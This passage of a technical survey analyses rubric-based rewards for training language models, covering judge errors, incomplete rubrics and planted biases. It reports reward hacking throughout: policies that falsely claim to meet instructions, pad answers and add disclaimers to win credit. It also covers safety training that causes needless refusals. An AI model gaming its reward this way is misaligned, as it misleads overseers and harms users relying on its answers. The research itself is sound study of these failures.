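The two versions of ReVeR provide a cleaner comparison. Rewarding label recovery raised average preference accuracy by one point but lowered the match with expert rubrics by five points on chat and eight on instruction following. On the instruction-following prompts, hard rules fell from 66.1% of the criteria to 52.5%. The generator dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy. Liu and Wang think hard rules declined because a tie earns no reward, and graded principles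 separate responses that yes-or-no rules leave tied.

When both responses in a pair are in Spanish, dropping the requirement to answer in Spanish doesn't affect how well a rubric recovers the preference label, because both responses meet the requirement. The omission would matter once a policy answered in English. A rubric for training policies therefore needs criteria that don't distinguish between the responses in the available pairs, but rewarding the generator for recovering labels doesn't encourage it to keep them.

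Reinforcement learning doesn't always make rubrics less like the experts' overall. Rubric-ARM wrote fewer criteria that no expert had listed, so its F1 was slightly higher than that of Rubric-RM, which learned only by imitation. But Rubric-ARM's recall was lower, at 25.3% against 28.9% on chat and 41.0% against 43.8% on instructions. In both comparisons, the generator trained to recover labels found fewer of the experts' requirements.

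Preference accuracy also poorly predicted how well the trained policy performed. Rubric-ARM was 2.4 points more accurate than Rubric-RM, yet the policy trained on it with GRPO scored 3.3 points lower and fell below the untrained policy. Training raised its win rate on Arena Hard from 52.9% to 62.0% but lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction, under strict checking, from 72.1% to 63.4%. It explicitly claimed to meet the instructions in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one for the untrained policy and at most two for each policy trained with ReVeR. Liu and Wang consider this consistent with reward hacking, since a judge without tools may accept the claim instead of counting the words as a program would.

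Xu and colleagues had reported the opposite result for the same reward model, Rubric-ARM. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the policy's strict IFEval score rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. The failure Liu and Wang observed must therefore depend partly on how they trained the policy, and neither preference accuracy nor the match with expert rubrics would have predicted it.

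## Rubrics as the reward for training a policy

When a rubric trains a policy, each response needs a score of its own. The standard reward has a judge answer yes or no for every criterion, then takes the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and c_k is 1 if the judge finds that response y meets it and 0 otherwise. Under the earlier pasta rubric, which has weights of 5, 3 and 1, the response "Yes, because water boils at about 93 °C there" scores (5 + 3) / 9 = 0.89, because it lacks only the practical advice. A complete answer scores 1, a bare "yes" scores 0.56, and a wrong answer that meets none of the other criteria scores 0.

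Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. This makes no difference in the usual version of GRPO, which already divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the formula also covers the right-or-wrong rewards used for mathematics, which are equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

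### A weighted sum or one overall score

A weighted sum lets small merits make up for a serious fault. For example, a response that gives the right boiling point and useful advice, but wrongly says that cooking takes no longer, earns 4/9, or about 0.44.

The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating, for instance from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the wrong answer as decisive, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But it is harder to see how the judge reached its rating, and the judge's own opinion of the response can influence the rating more. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods and got the best results overall from the single rating.

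One of their medical examples shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. In training, the rubric's two "essential" criteria have a weight of 1.0 each, the three "important" ones 0.7 each, the "optional" one 0.3 and the "pitfall" 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq earns at least 1.7/5.3 = 0.32, even though a response that misses an essential point is invalid under the instructions for writing these rubrics.

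The pitfall criterion makes this worse. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake, but this one begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that took it literally would give the response another 0.9 points for leaving out the warning, raising its reward to 0.49.

### Rules beside a preference-trained reward model

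Early systems kept the preference-trained reward model and added written rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with the help of web searches. The rules included not making threats and not offering financial advice. Paid participants tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then marked whether it had. One reward model learned from these marks to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule, and another learned from people's choices between responses. Sparrow's designers then had to work out how to combine the two models' scores, a problem that remains current.

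For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues averaged the scores for all the rules and added the result to the preference score, along with automatic rewards for valid and concise output. The preference and rule models' scores had different ranges, so they first rescaled each model's scores by their average and spread. If a response is two standard deviations above average on preference and one below average on the rules, the two scores add up to +1. A response that people like can therefore earn an above-average reward despite breaking a rule.

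To choose among several candidate responses when Sparrow was in use, the researchers instead converted the preference score to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response followed each rule. If a response has only a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and certainly complies with the rest, the ordinary average falls by 4% and the geometric mean by 18%. The geometric mean therefore penalises a single likely violation more heavily, but still doesn't rule the response out.

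People preferred Sparrow's answers to those of versions that relied on prompting alone, and Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations designed to make it do so. Training on preferences alone had made rule-breaking more common. Glaese and colleagues suspect that the preference and rule scores sometimes conflicted because many people who compared responses had never worked with the rules, and so might have chosen responses that broke them. Sparrow also did no better than its baselines on some rules, including those on insults, stereotypes and medical advice, for which the researchers had collected less data.

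Using rules seemed to reduce the number of labels needed. Glaese and colleagues compared the rule-based model with a general classifier that learned only whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured how often each model ranked a random violating conversation above a random compliant one. The rule-based model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, the rule-based model scored 0.81, which was still higher than the general classifier's score with all of it. However, the rule-based model answered in words while the general classifier used a separate output layer, so the rules may not account for the entire difference.

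Checking responses one at a time also misses faults that appear only across many responses. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but reinforcement learning raised its bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on a test of ambiguous questions about social groups.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used rules to teach a model when and how to refuse unsafe requests. Researchers at OpenAI wrote simple statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability φ_i that each statement was true of a response. The total reward was

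$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

where R_RM comes from a reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. A small set of additional features combined several statements into classes, such as "ideal" for a response with every desired property and no undesired one.

Sparrow's designers gave the two rescaled scores equal weight, whereas Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to correct the reward model's mistakes. They generated responses of known quality for each prompt and penalised the weights whenever a better response's combined score wasn't at least 1 higher than a worse one's. If a user asks for malware, and the reward model gives 1.0 to a response that provides it and 0.2 to a polite refusal, the rules have to contribute at least 1.8 in favour of the refusal. When the researchers set the weights by hand instead, the policy generally refused more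 safe requests.

The researchers compared training with the rules to training with human safety labels and to training for helpfulness alone. Members of the team evaluated the results without knowing which model had written each response.

| Safety guidance | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
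| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with rules outperformed helpfulness-only training by an amount close to the margins of error. The benefit is clearer on a set of unsafe requests from real conversations, where the helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, the policy trained with rules did so 96% of the time, and the policy trained with human labels almost always did.

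The human labels led to more needless refusals partly because of how the researchers had collected them. The first policy trained on these labels refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a refusal ranked as bad. The result in the table comes from training again after the researchers added such examples. A rule against needless refusals penalises each one the policy writes, whether or not labellers have seen an example. The comparison therefore shows a real advantage of rules, but better labels might have narrowed the gap.

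Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 responses by hand, which they used to refine the instructions for the model that checked the statements. On an automated test, a smaller policy trained with the rules reached an F1 of 94.1, compared with 85.7 with the full set of human labels and 81.5 with human labels for only 518 responses. The researchers also had to write the statements and repeatedly revise the instructions, so the work did not shrink in proportion to the number of labels. The checking model also had to be large. One comparable in size to GPT-4 judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, while the smallest one tested did so 44% of the time.

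The researchers caution that rules like these suit behaviour that is easy to describe, and that essay quality is much harder to capture in rules. They suggest leaving such qualities to the preference-trained reward model.

### Rubrics in place of a reward model

Gunjal and colleagues replaced the preference-trained reward model with rubrics for questions in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 prompts for each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both with access to a reference answer. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

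The main baseline used the same judge to rate each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but the HealthBench result needs some caution because GPT-4o mini supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and the test itself consists of rubrics. A fixed list of four general criteria (accuracy, completeness, concision and usefulness) worked less well than separate rubrics for each prompt.

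A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps explain where the gain comes from. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
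| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raises the score by 7.8 points, out of the 12 that separate the lowest score from the highest. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from the knowledge it gives the judge, as with the critiques from stronger models in earlier experiments. The weakest rubrics beat a reference answer by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even these as significantly better. Another of the paper's experiments, apparently with the same setup as the last row, scored 37.2%, so the difference between human and model-written rubrics may also be due to chance.

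Removing the importance labels from the criteria raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes matter, though confusing wording, as in the bicarbonate example, may have contributed.

The benefit of rubrics also varied with the judge. Across four judges, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.1 and 4.7 points higher than those trained on unguided ratings. The largest gain came with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

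None of the baselines was a preference-trained reward model. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models learn to reward superficial features such as length, but they did not test whether rubrics do better. Rubrics can also be combined with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with right-or-wrong rewards for questions with known answers outperformed using either alone.

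### Checklists that become preference pairs

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did compare written criteria with preference-trained reward models. They used 130,000 instructions from WildChat and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as follows:

1. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reads an instruction and several responses of varying quality, then lists the ways a response could fail. Each item becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100.
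2. The policy writes two responses.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average. Where a program can check the item exactly, they average in its result as well.
4. The weighted average of the items gives each response a total. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.
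5. The response with the higher total becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

Because this is plain DPO, the policy doesn't learn which item decided a label or how large the difference was.

The table compares this method with others that chose the preferred response differently. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, and the last two cover general requests.

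| Source of the labels | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
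| Qwen2.5-72B with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were best at teaching the policy to follow specific instructions, and were the only reward that didn't lower any of the instruction-following scores. But Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, with or without corrections for length and style, so the paper's title is too broad. Skywork also picked the better response more often on RewardBench, which again suggests that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how a trained policy will perform.

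The researchers give an example of how a checklist can help a judge. A user asked for a short greeting in Spanish. One response was correct, and the other mixed Spanish with fragments of several languages. The 72-billion-parameter model gave both responses 100 without a checklist, but with one it gave the correct response 95.2 and the other 0.

Checklists written from the instruction alone worked less well than those written after reading responses. Training with the instruction-only checklists gave a FollowBench score of 72.8, compared with 75.3, and left the policy slightly worse on IFEval than before training. This conflicts somewhat with Liu and Wang's argument for hiding responses from whoever writes the rubric. However, the responses here came from four small models and served as examples of possible failures, and the checklist writer had no label to explain, so the responses may have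 been less likely to steer the criteria towards one answer's wording.

### Rubrics aimed at the best responses

As a policy improves, obvious failures become rare, and the reward increasingly has to distinguish between good responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most reward hacking, which they call reward over-optimization. Their argument has four steps:

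1. Give each response that the original policy might write a true quality between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its other responses that it beats.
2. Suppose that a flawed reward puts the responses in the wrong order but produces the same overall distribution of scores.
3. With the usual penalty β for drifting from the original policy, training multiplies the probability of a response with score u by e^(u/β), up to a constant.
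4. The amount of drift is then the same for every wrong order, and the trained policy's win rate against the original is

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of a response that the flawed reward scores as u. The exponential gives high scores enormous influence. If β is 0.1, the tenth of responses with the highest scores receives 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the lowest tenth less than 0.01%. The formula gives these win rates for different errors at that value of β:

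| Error in the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 90% |
| Best half in reverse order | 60% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89% |
| Best tenth and worst tenth swapped | 33% |

Errors at the top clearly matter more than errors at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs above all to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, but the formula supports that conclusion less well. Reversing the order within the best tenth of responses lowers the result by only one point here, and could never lower it by more than ten, because the policy still writes responses from that tenth. Giving bad responses top scores does far more damage.

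The theory also assumes that a response's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good responses must get the same score. A judge that favours longer responses violates this assumption. The formula can still represent bad responses that get high scores, but it does not predict which ones will.

Zhang and colleagues used the argument to design a method for improving rubrics. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. A judge scores responses from strong models, and GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the two highest-scoring responses. It then revises the rubric to capture those differences, and the process repeats. Unlike the methods that learn rubrics from preference pairs, this one doesn't need labels for which response is better.

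In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each earned 18 of 20 points. GPT-4.1 noticed that only one recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After it added a criterion for this to the rubric and made other changes, the responses earned 25 and 22 of 27 points.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and tested it on general, medical and financial prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The medical results also include policies trained with Bradley–Terry reward models, which learned from GPT-4.1's preferences.

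| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, written from the prompt | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
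| Reward model trained on those and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Revising the rubrics also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% on financial prompts and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the revised rubrics delayed the decline.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreements between two models wouldn't affect the comparison, but as a result the win rates mainly measure how well the rubrics convey GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is better evidence that the answers improved, since physicians wrote its criteria.

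The revised rubrics ranked pairs of good responses correctly 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures can fall below 50%. Accuracy on weaker responses rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. This fits the theory. However, rubrics revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone were slightly more accurate on good responses (49.2%) but still produced a worse policy than rubrics revised with responses from 16 models.

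### Use in production models

Developers' reports suggest that written criteria have moved beyond small experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example of using rubrics to improve how well a model carries out tasks with tools. They describe a model that critiques the responses itself and weighs the criteria against its own prior judgement, which is closer to the single overall rating than to the weighted sum. Their description doesn't cover how much the rubrics contributed.

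Mu and colleagues designed their method for a chatbot that OpenAI periodically retrains as its policies change. The method suits this setting because adding a rule is quicker than collecting a new set of human labels. However, their experiments used a simplified safety policy, which they say does not reflect any real one. Gunjal, Viswanathan, Zhang and their colleagues trained only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether their gains would carry over to much larger models.

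### Fairness of the comparisons with reward models

The judge that scores responses against a rubric is often much stronger than the reward model it is compared with. Viswanathan and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter judge, sampled 25 times for every checklist item, with reward models of 27 and 8 billion parameters that score each response once. Grading the responses took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training each policy took about three hours. With five samples per item, grading took 40 hours and the results were about as good on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

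The judge's size doesn't explain the whole result, because the same model did much worse without a checklist. This is strong evidence that the checklist itself helped, but the two versions didn't use equal compute. The judge produced 25 scores per response without a checklist and 25 per checklist item with one.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the source of preferences for both the rubrics and the reward models, but the two methods had different resources. The reward models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from about 5,000 pairs for each source of responses. The best rubrics were revised using responses from 16 strong models, and GPT-4.1 mini served as the judge that applied them throughout training. The initial rubrics, which had the same judge but not the extra responses, produced a lower win rate than the reward model trained only on the policy's own responses.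 Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that other teams have trained Bradley–Terry models successfully on up to 20 million examples. Their results therefore favour revised rubrics when data is scarce, but are weak evidence about how those rubrics compare with a reward model trained on far more data.

The comparison by Mu and colleagues is the most even in model size, because the model that checked the rules and the reward models were the same size. Its weakness is the human safety data, which the researchers had to repair after the first attempt failed.

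A fairer test would compare policies trained with a rubric to policies trained with a reward model that is as large as the rubric's judge, has learned from plenty of preference pairs, and uses the same amount of computation per response. Kawabata and Sugawara matched computation when they measured accuracy on preference pairs, but none of the policy experiments here did.

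## How policies exploit a rubric and its judge

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without writing better responses. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a response to the pasta question says only that pasta takes longer because water behaves differently at high altitude, and recommends tasting it. Under the earlier rubric it earns 6 of 9 points because it never says that water boils at a lower temperature, but a lenient judge might infer this and award all 9. Another response might meet all three criteria but add a page about mountain weather and claim that a pinch of salt brings the boiling point back to 100 °C. Even a perfect judge would give it 9, because the rubric doesn't penalize padding or false claims. A better judge would therefore correct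 only the first response's score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judge errors and gaps in the rubrics separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for judge errors by comparing the training judge's verdicts with those of stronger judges using the same rubrics. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had the stronger judges work without them.

### A weak judge and a strong one

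Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each field, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model. The runs otherwise had the same settings.

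A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges but played no part in training. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. A good judge does not have to be huge, since the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS reached 90% on medical criteria. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B reached only 62%, mostly because it credited criteria that the panel rejected.

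The researchers then asked how much of what the policy had just learned to earn was false credit. They tested the policy on 300 prompts per field every 25 training steps and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. The weight of a criterion is w. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not do so 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the policy's pasta answer newly earns the 3 points for the boiling point and the 1 point for advice, and the whole panel rejects the first of these, the exploitation rate is 3/4, or 75%. If even one panel model accepted it, the rate would be 0, so the measure counts only clear cases.

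With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend.

These rates are high partly because they count only new credits. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria, compared with 39% at the start of the measurements. A criterion on which the judge's verdict is inconsistent can gain and lose credit from one checkpoint to the next, so doubtful verdicts make up a large share of new credits even if the policy has learned nothing.

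False credits must have accumulated, because the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off. The rise in the rate therefore can't be due only to real improvements becoming rarer while false credits stayed as common as before. Training with the weak judge was still useful, since the medical policy's reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36.

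Results on HealthBench were similar. The untrained policy scored 0.214 on 1,000 of its conversations. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The fall under the weak judge erased 19% of the earlier gain according to the paper's table of scores, though its text gives 25%. Because GPT-4.1 did the scoring, the result doesn't depend on the panel, but it still depends on rubrics and so can't show whether the policy got worse in ways that no criterion covers.

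### How reliable the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. They compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per field, using macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. Out of a perfect 100, panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both.

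The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the strong judge credits a response with meeting a criterion and the panel disagrees, the panel isn't necessarily right, although a unanimous rejection carries more weight than one model's opinion. Some of the 15–28% exploitation measured under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement between judges. Disagreement is a less likely explanation for the rising rates under the weak judge, because the HealthBench score also fell.

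The experts had marked responses from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well with a judge. A panel member could be reliable on ordinary responses and still make the same mistakes as the training judge on unusual ones. If every panel member makes the same mistake as the training judge, the exploitation rate doesn't count it.

Policy size made little difference to exploitation within the range tested. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. These earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

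### Three kinds of judge error

The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups.

| Error | Share | Example from the study | Pasta equivalent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three examples, each with an explanation. The judge accepted several examples without checking for the explanations. | The criterion asks for the boiling point and the reason it is lower. The response gives only the temperature. |
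| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The response made a recommendation but left out the required explanation of why it was necessary. | The response says that water behaves differently, and the judge infers that it boils at a lower temperature. |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the exact one required. | The response says that air is thinner at altitude, and the judge accepts this as a statement about boiling. |

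The partial matches are surprising because the judge's instructions were to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. The only exception was lists of examples introduced by words such as "including".

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic difficulties in checking rubrics rather than the quirks of one model. That is plausible, but their method may exaggerate the similarity between the fields, because GPT-5.4 had to describe each error without mentioning its subject matter.

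### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. They give the policy the rubric along with the prompt and let it write a response y. They then compare how probable the policy finds that same response with and without the rubric:

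$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

They average this over ten responses to each of 300 prompts. A gap of −0.3 means that removing the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token (a word or piece of a word) to about 74% of its former value. If the gap moves towards zero, the policy has come to write much the same way without the rubric as with it.

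The comparison works because a policy that can read the rubric already follows it fairly well. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical policy earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel, about twice the highest reward that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric in the prompt. Responses written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they provided a stable target.

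In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, as the panel's reward stopped improving, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. Stopping early would have brought only a small benefit. For the medical policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's reward, compared with at most 0.13% when choosing by the gap.

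The gap can be used to detect judge errors but probably not an incomplete rubric, because it is measured against the policy's own attempt to follow that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although the responses had become much worse by then in ways the rubrics barely covered.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of these (86%). Without them, it preferred the original model on 355 (82%). On 304 prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it. The paper's main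 text gives the two preference rates as 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't match these counts.

The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

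A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

To look for an explanation, the researchers had a language model classify nearly 13,000 rubric criteria. Criteria that a response can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the absence of errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier for a rubric's writer to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader.

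Training improved the policy on the presence criteria, which carried more weight. It met 27.6% of them before training and 42.5% after, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy was adding material that might match a criterion, much as reward models learned to pad their critiques when they were rewarded for recall.

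For the same prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong didn't rise (−0.01). The longer responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims, which is still bad for a patient who acts on an error. These correlations can't show that the imbalance caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

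Results on HealthBench's prompts loosely fit the explanation. Its physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. With these rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 57%, a much weaker reversal. However, the policy was the same one, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics. It also wrote shorter responses to HealthBench's prompts, which may be why the reversal was weaker.

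### Judges without a rubric

The panel's preference for the original model also depends on the standards it was told to apply. The panel rated five qualities, and padding directly lowers the score on two of them, conciseness and relevance. It scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a long response with five errors scored lower than a short one with two, even if the same share of claims was false in each. The panel also had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but someone who wanted a thorough answer might apply others.

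Each of the three models preferred the original on 68% to 73% of prompts. Because they all followed the same instructions, their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias towards short answers.

Stronger support comes from criteria that physicians wrote. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the criteria for individual conversations, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a set that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria test whether the response gets the important decision right, such as stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion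 by meeting easy ones.

They also showed pairs of responses to two judges without any rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained policy. In science they disagreed, with GPT-5.6-luna choosing the untrained model in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. A judge without a rubric evidently has strong preferences of its own, and a study that used only one of these two would have reached a confident conclusion about science that the other judge contradicted.

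The results in dialogue and writing also suggest that training on rubrics doesn't always make responses worse overall. Medicine may be especially vulnerable because one wrong or buried recommendation can outweigh many correct remarks, whereas extra detail in a story may do no harm.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell when exploitation begins, because nobody knows all of the judge's biases or the true quality of the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response by the rubric and another looks only for a particular feature. The policy's reward is

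$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can follow the clean score and the bonus separately, but the policy receives only the total.

They tried four features on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical advice:

- particular words, such as "empower" in VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" in HealthBench
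- a warm tone, such as blessings or reassuring closing remarks
- self-praise, such as a note that the response meets every requirement
- a fixed format, such as an answer in exactly three sections

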